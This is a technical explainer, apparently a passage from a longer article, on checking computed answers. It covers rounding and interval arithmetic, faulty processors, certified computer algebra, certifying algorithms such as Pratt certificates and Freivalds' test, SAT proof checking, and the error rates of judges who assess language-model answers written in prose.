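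One exact method that the article describes finds the determinant's remainders on division by several primes and reconstructs the determinant from them. For example, the determinant of the table with columns (3, 4) and (5, −2) leaves remainder 2 on division by 7 and remainder 7 on division by 11. Many whole numbers have both remainders, but a determinant's absolute value is never larger than the product of the columns' lengths (the *Hadamard bound*), which here is 5 × √29, or about 26.9. The only whole number within this bound that has both remainders is −26, so the determinant is −26.

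The bound would probably also have let the trio rule out both of Mathematica's values without a second system, since it is usually around 10⁹⁷⁶⁶ for a table made by their recipe. The next section covers tests of this kind, which need little computation.

Comparing two systems works on a much wider range of questions. Sarma and Hay suggest that agreement should raise confidence significantly if the systems were developed independently or have fundamentally different architectures. Agreement should count for much less if both systems call the same library, because a bug in that library would give the same wrong answer twice. A builder therefore needs to know which algorithm each system uses, which is hard to find out when the software is closed.

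### Rounding, cancellation and intervals

Most numerical software stores only a fixed number of digits. The integral of xⁿ shows how that can ruin an answer even when the formula is valid. Between 1 and 2, and with h standing for n + 1, the integral is

(2ʰ − 1) / h.

Suppose that h is 10⁻⁹, so that n is very close to −1 but not equal to it. The correct answer is about 0.693. A program that keeps ten significant digits proceeds as follows:

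1. It computes 2ʰ = 1.00000000069… and stores 1.000000001.
2. It subtracts 1 and gets 0.000000001, with no further rounding.
3. It divides by h and returns 1.

The rounding in the first step changed the number by about one part in three billion, yet the final answer is 44% too large. The subtraction removed the correct leading digits and left only the last one, which rounding had changed. Numerical analysts call this *cancellation*. For h = 10⁻¹⁰ the program stores 2ʰ as exactly 1 and returns 0. Ordinary processors keep about 16 digits, so the problem still occurs, but only when n is closer to −1.

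Exact arithmetic prevents such errors where it applies. A program can store 1/3 without rounding, as a pair of whole numbers. But it cannot store 2ʰ this way for h = 10⁻⁹, because that number is irrational. The numerators and denominators of exact fractions can also grow very fast. If a program starts with x = 1/3 and repeatedly replaces x by 4x(1 − x), the denominator squares at each step, to 9, 81, 6,561 and so on, and has about 500 million digits after 30 steps.

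*Interval arithmetic* keeps track of rounding. The program stores two numbers that enclose the true value, and after every operation it rounds the lower one down and the upper one up. In the example, 2ʰ lies between 1.000000000 and 1.000000001. Subtracting 1 gives bounds of 0 and 0.000000001, and dividing by h gives bounds of 0 and 1. As long as each operation rounds correctly, the true value must lie between the bounds, and 0.693 does. The bounds are so far apart that the user can see the calculation has established almost nothing, which was not apparent from the answer 1.

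Interval arithmetic sometimes gives wide bounds even though the true value is well determined. If x lies between 0 and 1, so does 1 − x, and multiplying the two intervals gives bounds of 0 and 1 for x(1 − x), although the product never exceeds 1/4. The bounds are too wide because the method ignores the fact that both factors contain the same x, and so allows both to be 1 at once. Treating the lower and upper halves of the range separately reduces the upper bound to 1/2 but requires doing the calculation twice. With ten variables, halving every range would require 1,024 calculations. Rewriting the expression as 1/4 − (x − 1/2)², where x appears only once, gives the right bound immediately, but someone has to find that form.

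Repetition makes the problem worse. Suppose a program has confined a point to a small upright square and then turns the plane by 45° about the square's centre. The square is now tilted, but intervals can describe only upright boxes, so the program encloses it in an upright square √2 times as wide. After eight turns every point is back where it started, but the computed square is 16 times as wide as the original. After 80 turns it is about a trillion times as wide. The bounds are still correct, but they are too wide to be useful. Simulations of planets or machines repeat steps like this thousands of times, so plain interval arithmetic often fails on them, and programmers need more elaborate shapes than boxes.

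Kaliszyk and Wiedijk's prototype gives approximate numbers with a similar guarantee. For 1/3 to eight places, it returns 0.33333333 plus a named remainder, and a theorem in the proof assistant shows that the error is less than one unit in the last place.

### Processors that miscalculate

All of this assumes that the processor carries out each instruction correctly. In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor at Lynchburg College, found that Intel's Pentium got some divisions wrong. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 should give 1.33382…, but the chip returned 1.33373…. Multiplying the chip's answer by the divisor gives a number 256 less than the original. The division circuit looked up values in a table, and some entries were missing. *Byte* magazine estimated that the fault would affect about one in nine billion divisions of random numbers. Intel announced a recall that December.

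The Pentium fault was a design error, so a second Pentium of the same design would have given the same wrong answer. Recent work concerns faults in individual chips, which arise in manufacture or develop with use. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes one such fault, traced at Facebook after files had gone missing from a database. One core, a processing unit within a chip, computed the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156, though it handled 1.1⁵² and 1.1⁷⁸ correctly. The software used this calculation to work out file sizes, so it treated the files as empty and did not write them, and the machine's logs showed no fault.

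Tests on hundreds of thousands of Facebook's machines found hundreds of faulty processors. Similarly, *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reported a few faulty cores per several thousand machines at Google.

More recent figures are no better. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, estimate that about 1,000 in every million of Google's chips can corrupt results silently. Across 11 hardware platforms, the figure ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million, with no clear improvement in newer generations, and the team regards these as lower bounds. On one widely used platform, testing before the machines entered service found only 12% of the defective ones. Meta (2025), in an article on how it keeps its AI hardware reliable, also gives a rate of about one fault per thousand devices, compared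 with one per million for the random bit flips that engineers used to worry about most.

A defective chip gives wrong outputs only intermittently. In Google's tests, the median rate was about one wrong output every 51 days of checking (820,000 per billion hours). For defective AI accelerators running real training jobs, it was one every 45 days.

If an oracle answers a question by running for an hour on one randomly chosen chip, these figures imply that the chance of a wrong output is roughly 1/1,000 × 1/1,200, or less than one in a million. That is negligible compared with the chance of a misformalisation. But 10,000 chips running for a month would produce about six wrong outputs. The true number could well be higher, because the calculation uses a median and the worst chips make errors far more often.

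According to *On the Vulnerability of FHE Computation to Silent Data Corruption* (2026), error-correcting codes protect memory effectively, but neither they nor duplicate circuits eliminate silent errors, and the extra hardware is often expensive. In *SDCs in the Wild* (2026), Zheng, Wang and colleagues studied 23 defective graphics processors from a cluster that ByteDance uses to train language models. In their experience, the usual test programs miss more than 60% of defective devices because many faults appear only with particular data. Their tool therefore reruns the exact job that went wrong, with the same input.

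Repeating a calculation is a good check, but the repetition has to run on different hardware. SRE Weekly's *Issue #273* quotes a case from the Google paper in which a faulty core made errors while encrypting data. When the same core decrypted the result, its errors cancelled out and the original data came back, so a test run only on that core would have passed every time. Decrypting the data on any other core produced gibberish.

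If two machines get different results from the same calculation, something is wrong, and a third machine usually shows which one is faulty. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman et al., 2026) describes how Meta makes such comparisons on servers with AMD processors. The software computes a checksum for a training step and replays the step. If the results differ, all the processors in that server perform the same calculation, and the one whose result differs from all the others is the suspect. This method found more than twice as many corruptions as the vendor's own tool.

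The comparison works only if healthy machines produce identical results, which they may not. Adding the same rounded numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and large parallel programs don't always add in the same order. The Meta team had to separate these differences from real faults. The comparison is much easier for an oracle that returns whole numbers or formulas, since there is usually one right output.

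### Joining computer algebra to a proof assistant

The guards so far make errors rarer or easier to notice, but they don't prove that an answer is right. A proof assistant can do that, though it is much weaker at algebra. Sarma and Hay list four ways of combining it with a computer algebra system, following Kaliszyk and Wiedijk:

| Arrangement | Example | Trust in the algebra system | Main cost |
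|---|---|---|---|
| A prover inside the algebra system | Theorema | Complete | Proofs inherit every fault of the algebra |
| A shared language for exchanging formulas | OpenMath | Left to the receiving program | Everyone must agree on what each symbol means |
| A bridge between two particular systems | Isabelle and Maple, or Lean and Mathematica | Anything from complete to none | A translator for each pair of systems |
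| An algebra system inside the proof assistant | Kaliszyk and Wiedijk's prototype | None | Rebuilding the algebra from scratch |

The simplest kind of bridge between a computer algebra system and Lean accepts each result from the algebra system as an axiom. This is fast, but it can let Lean prove false statements even when the algebra system behaves as its users expect. For example, computer algebra systems routinely simplify x/x to 1. If a bridge passed x/x = 1 to Lean as an axiom about all numbers x, one could set x = 0. Lean defines 0/0 as 0, so it would follow that 0 = 1, and from that Lean would accept a proof of any statement.

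A more careful bridge uses the algebra system only to suggest answers, which the proof assistant then checks. For example, Mathematica might factor a polynomial, and Lean would then multiply the factors out and prove that the product equals the original. If the factorization were wrong, the proof would fail, and the user would get no answer instead of a wrong one. Lewis (2021) built a link between Lean and Mathematica that treats Mathematica as an untrusted oracle and verifies some of its computations in Lean, so the verified results don't depend on Mathematica being correct.

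This works well for factors, but less well for a claim such as "these are all the solutions", which can't be checked just by substituting the solutions into the equation. Kaliszyk and Wiedijk explain that in such cases the algebra system can also pass on a list of the rules it applied. The proof assistant looks for a theorem matching each rule and tries to build a proof from them. That requires access to the algebra system's intermediate steps, which a closed commercial program may not provide.

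Putting the algebra system inside the proof assistant avoids the translation. Kaliszyk and Wiedijk's prototype runs on the proof assistant HOL Light, and its users type expressions and read results much as they would in Maple. For each result, the prototype proves a theorem stating that the output equals the input. If it finds no simplification that it can prove, it returns the expression unchanged.

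The obvious objection to certified computer algebra is the amount of work needed to build it. Sarma and Hay estimate that existing computer algebra systems took many hundreds of person-years, and the prototype covered only a small part of what those systems do. It had no theory of functions with several branches, so it could not yet handle the integral that Maple got wrong. Kaliszyk and Wiedijk expected certified computer algebra to be only a constant factor slower than the ordinary kind, but they inferred this from the design and did not measure it.

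Hurd's *Computer Algebra Systems and Theorem Provers* describes a variant that avoids proving each result separately. Programmers write the algorithm in the proof assistant's language and prove once that it always returns correct answers. Hurd considers this approach sound and efficient but very hard. Laurent Théry used it for Buchberger's algorithm, a central method for systems of polynomial equations.

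All of these estimates are for proofs written by people. After the AI-generated proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the estimate of hundreds of person-years is probably a weaker objection than it was in 2017. Speed may be harder to obtain, because a verified algorithm has to compete with routines that specialists have tuned for decades, and a correctness proof does not establish how long the program takes.

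## Checking an answer without redoing the work

Most users don't need a proof that an algorithm is correct on every input. Someone who asks for a factor of 2⁶⁷ − 1 only wants that answer to be right. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) therefore recommends programs that justify each answer separately. For an input x, such a program returns an output y and a certificate w, and a checker tests whether w proves that y is correct for x.

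The certificate matters most when there are only a few possible answers. Checking a bare "yes" or "no" can't be much faster than working out the answer, because anyone with a fast checker could find the answer by trying both and keeping the one it accepted.

### Evidence for one answer

Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher came to this idea through a bug in LEDA, their library of algorithms. In 1991 they added a program that decides whether a network can be drawn on a flat surface without any lines crossing. Two years later a researcher sent them a network for which the program had answered no, along with a drawing of it that had no crossings. The published algorithm was correct, but the code implemented it incorrectly, and finding the mistake took days.

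The later version of the program gives evidence for both answers. For "yes", it lists the lines at each point in counterclockwise order. The checker uses these lists to count the faces (the regions of the drawing, including the outside). For a connected network with n points, m lines and f faces, the drawing has no crossings exactly when n + f = m + 2.

When the answer is "no", the program returns a Kuratowski subgraph, which might be five points all joined to one another. This subgraph has ten lines, so a flat drawing of it would need seven faces. But each face has at least three lines on its border, and each line borders at most two faces, so the drawing can have at most six faces.

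To trust a "no", the user only needs to understand the short argument that a network containing a Kuratowski subgraph can't be drawn flat. They don't need to know why every network that can't be drawn flat contains such a subgraph, which is the hard half of Kuratowski's theorem. LEDA's program has 900 lines of code, while the checker for "yes" has only 35 and the checker for "no" has 95.

A checker needs the user's own copy of the question. If a component misreads 2⁶⁷ − 1 as 2⁶⁶ and passes 2⁶⁶ to the checker, the checker will wrongly accept 2 as a factor. The checker must also test everything the user asked for. For a sorting program, it must test that the output is in order and that it contains the same entries as the input, because an empty list would pass the first test alone. Writing a checker can expose unstated conditions. Mehlhorn and Näher discovered this way that one of their programs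 worked only for networks without isolated points.

In *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, Blum and Kannan (1995) studied how to check programs that return no certificate. As McConnell and colleagues describe it, their checker can call the program on other inputs. The checker accepts with high probability if the program is right on all inputs, and rejects with high probability if the program is wrong on the user's input. If the program is right on the user's input but wrong on some other input, the checker may accept or reject.

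Suppose a program reports only whether a logical formula has a solution, and it answers "yes". The checker can set the first variable to "true" and call the program again to see whether the remaining formula still has a solution. If the program answers "no", the checker sets the variable to "false" instead. Repeating this with one call per variable gives a complete candidate solution, which the checker can test directly. If the candidate fails, at least one of the program's answers was wrong. This doesn't work when the original answer is "no", because there is no solution to build.

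For some questions, nobody knew how to produce a certificate quickly. McConnell and colleagues give the example of deciding whether a network stays connected after any two points are removed. Algorithms could do this in time proportional to the size of the network, but the best certifying algorithm known in 2010 took time proportional to the square of the number of points.

### Certificates for common questions

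A user can check a list of factors without further evidence by multiplying them together and comparing the product with the original number. This doesn't show that the factors are prime, so a user who wanted the full factorisation also needs evidence that each one is.

**Primes.** Vaughan Pratt showed in 1975 that every prime number has a short certificate. For 31, it consists of the number 3 and the prime factors of 30, which are 2, 3 and 5. The checker raises 3 to four powers and finds the remainders on division by 31:

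| Power | 3³⁰ | 3¹⁵ | 3¹⁰ | 3⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder | 1 | 30 | 25 | 16 |

Since 3³⁰ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 31, the remainders of the powers of 3 repeat in a cycle whose length divides 30. If the cycle were shorter than 30, its length would divide 15, 10 or 6, so 3¹⁵, 3¹⁰ or 3⁶ would also leave remainder 1. None of them does, so the cycle has length 30 and includes every number from 1 to 30. None of these numbers shares a factor greater than 1 with 31, because no power of a number that did could leave remainder 1. Therefore 31 is prime.

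The checker also has to confirm that 2, 3 and 5 are prime. For a large prime n, each prime factor of n − 1 comes with its own Pratt certificate, down to numbers small enough to check by hand. The number of multiplications grows roughly with the square of the number of digits, and completing these checks proves that n is prime. But writing the certificate requires factoring n − 1, which can be infeasible, so programs for large primes often use certificates based on elliptic curves instead.

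**Greatest common divisors.** Suppose a component reports that the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is 18. It can add the *Bézout coefficients* 4 and −5, for which

4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18.

The equation 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18 helps a checker confirm that 18 is the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must divide the left side, so it must divide 18. The checker also confirms that 18 divides both numbers, because either test alone can accept a wrong answer. The wrong answer 36 passes the test with coefficients, since 8 × 252 − 10 × 198 = 36, but 36 does not divide 198. The wrong answer 9 divides both numbers, but no whole-number coefficients produce it. An answer that passes both tests must be right, provided the arithmetic is correct. Finding the coefficients takes little extra work, since a small modification of Euclid's algorithm produces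 them along with the divisor.

**Linear programs.** A *linear program* asks for the largest or smallest value of a linear expression under linear constraints, such as the highest profit from limited steel and labour. Suppose x and y are not negative and the user wants the largest value of 2x + 3y for which

x + y ≤ 4 and x + 2y ≤ 6.

The component answers 10, at x = 2 and y = 2. Substituting these values shows that 10 is possible. Adding the two constraints gives 2x + 3y ≤ 10, which shows that nothing larger is possible. In general, one has to multiply each constraint by a nonnegative number before adding. These multipliers, here 1 and 1, are called a *dual solution*. Whenever a linear program has a best value, some dual solution proves it, but the user does not need to know why.

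Even the simpler half of this check, substituting the answer into the constraints, would have caught an error that McConnell and colleagues found in Mathematica 4.2. They asked for the smallest x that satisfies both x = 1 and x = 2. No such x exists, but Mathematica returned 2.

Most solvers for linear programs use rounded arithmetic, so the value of the solution and the bound from the dual rarely match exactly. But these solvers report which variables and constraints determine the optimum, and a checker can use this to recompute the primal and dual solutions in exact fractions. The checker still benefits from the solver's speed, and the solver's rounding errors can't make it accept a wrong answer.

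The certificate does not cover restrictions that the linear program leaves out. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is a common example, because each road is either in the route or not, while a linear program allows half a road. McConnell and colleagues give a network of six cities in which the shortest route has length 10, but the linear program has a solution of length 9. The dual solution proves only that no route is shorter than 9. A user who receives the shortest route with this certificate knows that it is at most 11% longer than necessary, but not that it is the shortest.

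**Integrals.** One can check an antiderivative by differentiating it and comparing the result with the original function. Differentiation follows fixed rules, so it is much easier than integration. The comparison can be harder, because two equal formulas may look very different. Daniel Richardson proved in 1968 that no algorithm can settle every such comparison for a class of formulas built from functions such as sines, exponentials and absolute values.

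Even a correct derivative doesn't guarantee a correct integral between two limits. One antiderivative of 1/(2 + cos x) is

(2/√3) · arctan(tan(x/2)/√3).

The formula's derivative is right wherever the formula has a value. The integral from x = 0 to x = 2π is about 3.63, but subtracting the formula's values at those limits gives 0, because both values are 0. This result must be wrong, since the function is never less than 1/3 and its integral must therefore be more than 2. The formula jumps by exactly the missing amount at x = π, where tan(x/2) has no value. A checker for integrals with limits must therefore also look for such jumps.

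### Testing a product with random numbers

Some answers can be checked quickly even when the component returns no certificate. *Casting out nines* is an old example, which al-Khwarizmi described in his book on algebra. To check that 37 × 58 = 2,146, one adds the digits of each number until a single digit remains. This turns 37 into 1, 58 into 4 and 2,146 into 4, which matches 1 × 4. The wrong answer 2,147 would give 5.

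The test compares remainders on division by 9, so it misses every error that is a multiple of 9. Swapping two digits always causes such an error, so 2,164 passes too. To catch these errors, a checker can compare remainders on division by a randomly chosen prime instead. Any error has only a few prime factors, so most primes expose it. According to a bound that McConnell and colleagues prove, a test with a random prime below 2³³ (about 8.6 billion) misses a wrong product with probability at most 1/1,024 if all the numbers have at most 308 digits.

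Rūsiņš Freivalds published a similar test for products of matrices, which are square tables of numbers, in 1977. Suppose a component claims that AB = C, where

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]] and C = [[19, 22], [43, 51]].

The last entry of C should be 50. The checker picks a vector r whose entries are each 0 or 1 at random. It computes Br, multiplies the result by A, and compares that with Cr. If C is right, the two must agree. With this C, the four possible vectors give:

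| r | Br | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Missed |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Missed |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Exposed |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Exposed |

The vector (1, 0) misses the error because it multiplies the whole second column of C by 0. Two of the four vectors expose the error, so the chance of missing it is 1/2.

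The chance is never more than 1/2, whatever the size of the matrices and wherever the errors are. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry, say the entry e in column j of some row. When the checker multiplies that row by r, it gets

e × rⱼ + (the contribution of the other columns).

Suppose the checker has chosen every entry of r except rⱼ, so the other columns contribute a fixed number s. The total is s if rⱼ is 0, and s + e if rⱼ is 1. These totals differ because e is not 0, so at most one of them can be 0. Therefore, at least one of the two equally likely choices of rⱼ exposes the error.

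If the checker repeats the test k times with independent vectors, an incorrect C passes every round with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ. After 20 rounds, that probability is less than one in a million. A correct C always passes, so the test is complete.

The bound holds for every wrong matrix, which makes it much more useful than a false acceptance rate measured on a sample of errors. In the earlier example of a component that is right only 10% of the time, 31% of the accepted answers were wrong. With 20 rounds of Freivalds' test, fewer than one in 100,000 accepted answers would be wrong.

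Multiplying two matrices with n = 10,000 rows and columns by the usual method takes n³, or a trillion, multiplications of single numbers. One round of the test needs three products of a matrix and a vector, which take at most 3n², or 300 million. Twenty rounds take at most 6 billion, about 170 times fewer than the full product. Faster multiplication methods reduce the advantage but don't remove it. Strassen's method, for example, would need roughly 170 billion multiplications, about 28 times as many as the test.

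Instead of repeating the check, the checker can pick the random entries from a larger set. If it picks each entry of r from a million different numbers, at most one value of rⱼ can hide the error, so a single round misses it with probability at most one in a million. But the checker then has to work with larger numbers.

The test depends on two conditions. First, the component must not have access to r before it returns C. If it had access and r was (1, 0), it could put anything in the second column and still pass. Second, the arithmetic must be exact. With rounded numbers, A(Br) and Cr usually differ slightly even when C is as accurate as the format allows, so the checker has to tolerate small differences and can miss an error smaller than its tolerance.

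### Testing whether two formulas are equal

The same idea works for equations between polynomials. Consider the identity

(a² + b²)(u² + v²) = (au − bv)² + (av + bu)²,

which is true, and suppose a component returns it with au + bv in place of au − bv. The two sides then differ by 4abuv. A checker that substitutes random numbers for the four variables will notice unless at least one of them is 0. If it picks each number from 0 to 999, the chance of missing the error is about 0.3994%.

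The *Schwartz–Zippel lemma* gives a bound for all such tests. Let P be the difference between the two sides, and let d be its total degree, the largest sum of exponents in any term. If P is not the zero polynomial and the checker picks each variable independently from a set S of numbers, then

probability that P comes out as 0 ≤ d / |S|,

where |S| is the number of elements in S. In the example, d is 4 and |S| is 1,000, so the bound is 0.4%, only slightly above the true chance.

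With one variable, the lemma holds because a nonzero polynomial of degree d has at most d roots. With more variables, we can write P in powers of the first variable, where i is the highest power that appears. The coefficient of that power is a nonzero polynomial in the other variables, with degree at most d − i. By induction on the number of variables, this coefficient is 0 at random values with probability at most (d − i)/|S|. If it is not 0, P becomes a polynomial of degree i in the first variable, and a random value is one of its roots with probability at most i/|S|. The probability that P is 0 is therefore at most the sum of these two bounds, d/|S|.

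This test can avoid an enormous amount of algebra. Expanding the product (x₁ + y₁)(x₂ + y₂)…(x₅₀ + y₅₀) gives 2⁵⁰ terms, about a quadrillion, but finding its value at one point takes 50 additions and 49 multiplications. The test would also suit a proposed counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that consists of three polynomials of degree seven, whose Jacobian determinant has degree at most 18. If a component gives a constant as the value of the determinant, the checker can compute the determinant at one random point, with each coordinate picked from a billion values. A wrong constant would pass with probability at most 18 in a billion. For a published theorem, it would still be better to expand the determinant, which leaves no doubt and is easy at this size.

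The lemma doesn't apply to formulas with square roots, absolute values or sines. A clear disagreement at a random point still refutes an equation between such formulas, but there is no general bound on the chance that a false equation passes the test. For example, √(x²) and x agree at every positive x, so testing only positive numbers will never reveal that they differ.

### Correcting a program that is usually right

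A checker can reject a wrong answer, but it doesn't supply the right one. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld found a way to recover the right answer from a program that errs on only a small share of inputs. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) explains their method using several kinds of multiplication as examples.

Suppose a program is meant to return the last two digits of a product. It is wrong for at most 1/16 of all pairs of inputs, but nobody knows which. The user wants the last two digits of 37 × 58, and this may be one of the bad pairs. So the corrector does not ask for it directly. It splits each number into two random parts, keeping only the last two digits of each sum:

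1. It picks 91 at random and writes 37 as 91 + 46, which is 137.
2. It picks 23 at random and writes 58 as 23 + 35.
3. It asks the program for 91 × 23, 46 × 23, 91 × 35 and 46 × 35, and receives 93, 58, 85 and 10.
4. It adds these and gets 246, so the answer is 46.

The full product is 2,146, which confirms the result. Each of the four questions, taken by itself, is a completely random pair, even though the user's pair was not. Each answer is therefore wrong with probability at most 1/16, and all four are right with probability at least 3/4. The corrector repeats the procedure with new random parts and returns the most common result. It needs 12 ln(1/β) repetitions to make the probability of a wrong result at most β. For an error probability of one in a million, this is 166 repetitions, or 664 calls to the program.

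The method depends on the program's error rate on random inputs, which the user has to establish first. A *self-tester* can do this without a second program known to be correct. It picks random numbers x₁, x₂ and y, and checks that the program's answers for x₁ × y and x₂ × y add up to its answer for (x₁ + x₂) × y. A program that always returned 0 would pass this test, so the tester also checks that increasing one factor by 1 increases the answer by the other factor. With the settings in Warmbrand's guide, the tester almost always passes programs that err on at most 1/864 of inputs and almost always fails those that err on 1/16 or more. Programs with error rates in between may pass or fail.

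Self-correction is possible only when the answers to random questions can be combined into an answer to the user's question. Besides multiplication of numbers, it also works for multiplying matrices and polynomials over finite number systems, and for computing powers modulo a fixed number. A similar trick could have helped users of the faulty Pentium. Multiplying both numbers in a division by the same random factor leaves the quotient unchanged, apart from rounding, and makes it very unlikely that the new pair is one the chip divides incorrectly. Nobody knows such a trick for most questions that need a proof.

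### Proofs that nothing exists

A *SAT solver* takes a formula about variables that are each true or false, and either finds values that satisfy it or reports that it is unsatisfiable. A checker can verify the values by substituting them into the formula, but it has nothing to substitute if the solver returns only "unsatisfiable".

A bug in cvc5 shows how wrong such a report can be. Like Z3, cvc5 is an *SMT solver*, which extends the methods of SAT solvers to arithmetic and other theories. According to TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver*, the program returned "unsatisfiable" for a single equation,

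2w₀ + w₁ = 4,

in arithmetic modulo a 77-digit prime. One solution is w₀ = 2 and w₁ = 0. Part of the solver treated the left side as a binary number with the two digits w₀ and w₁. A binary number with two digits is at most 3, so the solver concluded that 4 was impossible. But nothing in the question required w₀ and w₁ to be 0 or 1. The code did test whether they were binary digits, but only after it had drawn the conclusion. The repair, which went into cvc5 in February 2026, moved six lines.

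TBTL found the bug while testing a tool that verifies cryptographic programs. Such tools use the solver to search for an input that makes a program misbehave, and treat the program as safe if the solver returns "unsatisfiable". If that answer is wrong, the tool can certify a program that has a security hole, with no warning in the output.

Many SAT solvers can write out a proof that a formula is unsatisfiable. The formula is a list of *clauses*, each of which requires at least one of several conditions to hold. For example, no values of a and b satisfy all four of these clauses:

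- a or b
- a or not b
- not a or b
- not a or not b

In a proof, the solver adds new clauses one at a time until it reaches a contradiction. Here it could add the clause "a". To verify this step, the checker assumes that a is false. The first clause in the list then forces b to be true and the second forces it to be false, which is impossible, so a must be true. With a true, the last two clauses force b to be both true and false, so no values satisfy all the clauses. For each new clause, the checker assumes that the clause is false and follows the forced consequences, without guessing. It rejects the step if they don't lead to a conflict.

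Such proofs can be enormous. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) examines whether one can colour every positive whole number red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. For the numbers up to any given limit, this condition can be written as a finite formula with two clauses for each triple. For 3, 4, 5, one clause requires at least one of the three numbers to be red, and the other requires at least one to be blue. A colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825, so proving that the formula for 7,825 has no solution also proves that the positive whole numbers cannot all be coloured this way.

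The solver took about two days on 800 processor cores, and its proof filled almost 200 terabytes. Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte compressed certificate from which anyone can reconstruct the proof. Futurism's *World’s Largest Math Proof Solved. And It Takes Up 200 Terabytes* reports that reconstructing and verifying it takes about 30,000 processor hours. That is not much less than the roughly 38,000 core hours of the original search.

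A later check took even longer than the search. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a checker that is itself formally verified. To use it, the team first ran a solver again and split the problem into a million cases:

| Step | Processor time |
|---|---|
| Solving all the cases | 508 days |
| Converting the proofs into a more detailed format | 871 days |
| Checking that the cases cover every possible colouring | 12 minutes |
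| Checking the proofs | 2,608 days |

The detailed proofs filled 389 terabytes, and checking them took about five times as long as solving the problem. The certificate saved no computing time, but it means nobody has to trust the solver or the program that converted the proofs. Both are complicated programs optimised for speed, and mistakes like the one in cvc5 are easy to make in such programs.

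The check still depended on the formula correctly expressing the question about colourings. If a programmer left out half the triples and the formula was still unsatisfiable, the proof would be valid, since fewer restrictions make the result stronger. But if they added a triple that does not satisfy a² + b² = c², the formula might be unsatisfiable only because of that mistake. *Formally Verifying the Solution to the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem* closes this gap by using the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq, to formalise the translation into a formula, its simplification and the division into cases.

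The number of solutions of a formula is even harder to check. Nobody knows a certificate for it that is always short, but a checker can verify the count by asking the prover several rounds of questions.

### Which check to use

All entries in this table assume that the checker works correctly and has the question that the user meant.

| Query | Certificate or test | Checking cost | Remaining error |
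|---|---|---|---|
| Factors of a number | The factors | One multiplication | The factors may not be prime |
| Is n prime? (Yes) | Pratt certificate | Multiplications grow with the square of the number of digits | None |
| Greatest common divisor | Bézout coefficients | Two multiplications and two divisions | None |
| Best value of a linear program | Dual solution | One pass through the constraints, in exact fractions | None, but restrictions to whole numbers need separate proof |
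| Antiderivative | The formula itself | One differentiation and a test of equality | Jumps between the limits, and formulas whose equality nobody can decide |
| Product of two whole numbers | Remainders modulo a random prime | Three divisions and a small multiplication | At most 1/1,024 per prime below 2³³, for numbers of up to 308 digits |
| Product of two n × n matrices | Freivalds' test | At most 3n² multiplications per round | At most 2⁻ᵏ after k rounds |
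| Equality of two polynomials | Values at a random point | One evaluation of each side | At most d/\|S\| |
| Product from a program that errs on at most 1/16 of inputs | Self-correction | 12 ln(1/β) repetitions of four calls | At most β |
| Does a formula have a solution? (Yes) | The solution | One pass through the formula | None |
| Does a formula have a solution? (No) | A clause-by-clause proof | Sometimes more than solving the formula | None for the formula, but its translation from the question needs a separate check |

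## Deciding when to accept an answer written in prose

When a language model answers a question with an argument in English, there is usually no certificate to check. A person or a machine has to judge the argument, and every available judge sometimes accepts a wrong answer. The oracle can still be useful if its builder knows how often that happens and lets it decline to answer when the risk is too high.

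### The share of accepted answers that are wrong

The earlier calculation of this share assumed a checker that accepts every right answer. Judges of prose also reject some right ones, so the formula needs one more quantity, the share a of right answers that the checker accepts. With r for the component's reliability and f for the false acceptance rate, as before, accepted right answers make up a share ra of all questions. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is therefore

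(1 − r)f / (ra + (1 − r)f).

Suppose the component answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. A checker that accepts 95% of right answers and 14% of wrong ones lets through 760 right answers and 28 wrong ones, so about 3.6% of the answers the user sees are wrong. Both the component and the checker usually do worse on harder questions. If only 300 answers are right, and the checker still accepts 95% of right answers but now accepts 31% of wrong ones, the user sees 285 right answers and 217 wrong ones, so about 43% are wrong.

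Before using a published error rate in this formula, one has to know which answers it is a percentage of. In the first example, one author could report 14% "false positives", meaning the share of wrong answers that were accepted, and another could report 3.6%, meaning the share of accepted answers that were wrong. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) uses "false negative" for a flawed proof that the checker accepts, which most other studies call a false positive.

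### Asking the same model again

The simplest signal is agreement. The oracle asks the model the same question several times and accepts an answer if most attempts agree on it. This works well when faulty attempts rarely arrive at the same number.

Majority voting works badly when the model keeps making the same mistake. Suppose that on some question it gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time and the right answer 30% of the time. With five attempts, the wrong answer wins an absolute majority with probability 68%. With 101 attempts, the probability is about 98%, so on such a question more repetition makes the oracle more confident and more often wrong.

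Repeating a check has the same weakness. If a checker accepts 14% of wrong answers and its errors are independent, only about 0.3% of wrong answers will pass three checks. But suppose a second checker always misses the mistake in 10% of wrong answers and accepts each of the others with probability 4.4% per check. It also accepts 14% in a single check, but about 10% will pass three checks or even a hundred. To tell these checkers apart, a builder has to run the check several times on the same wrong answers and count how many pass every time.

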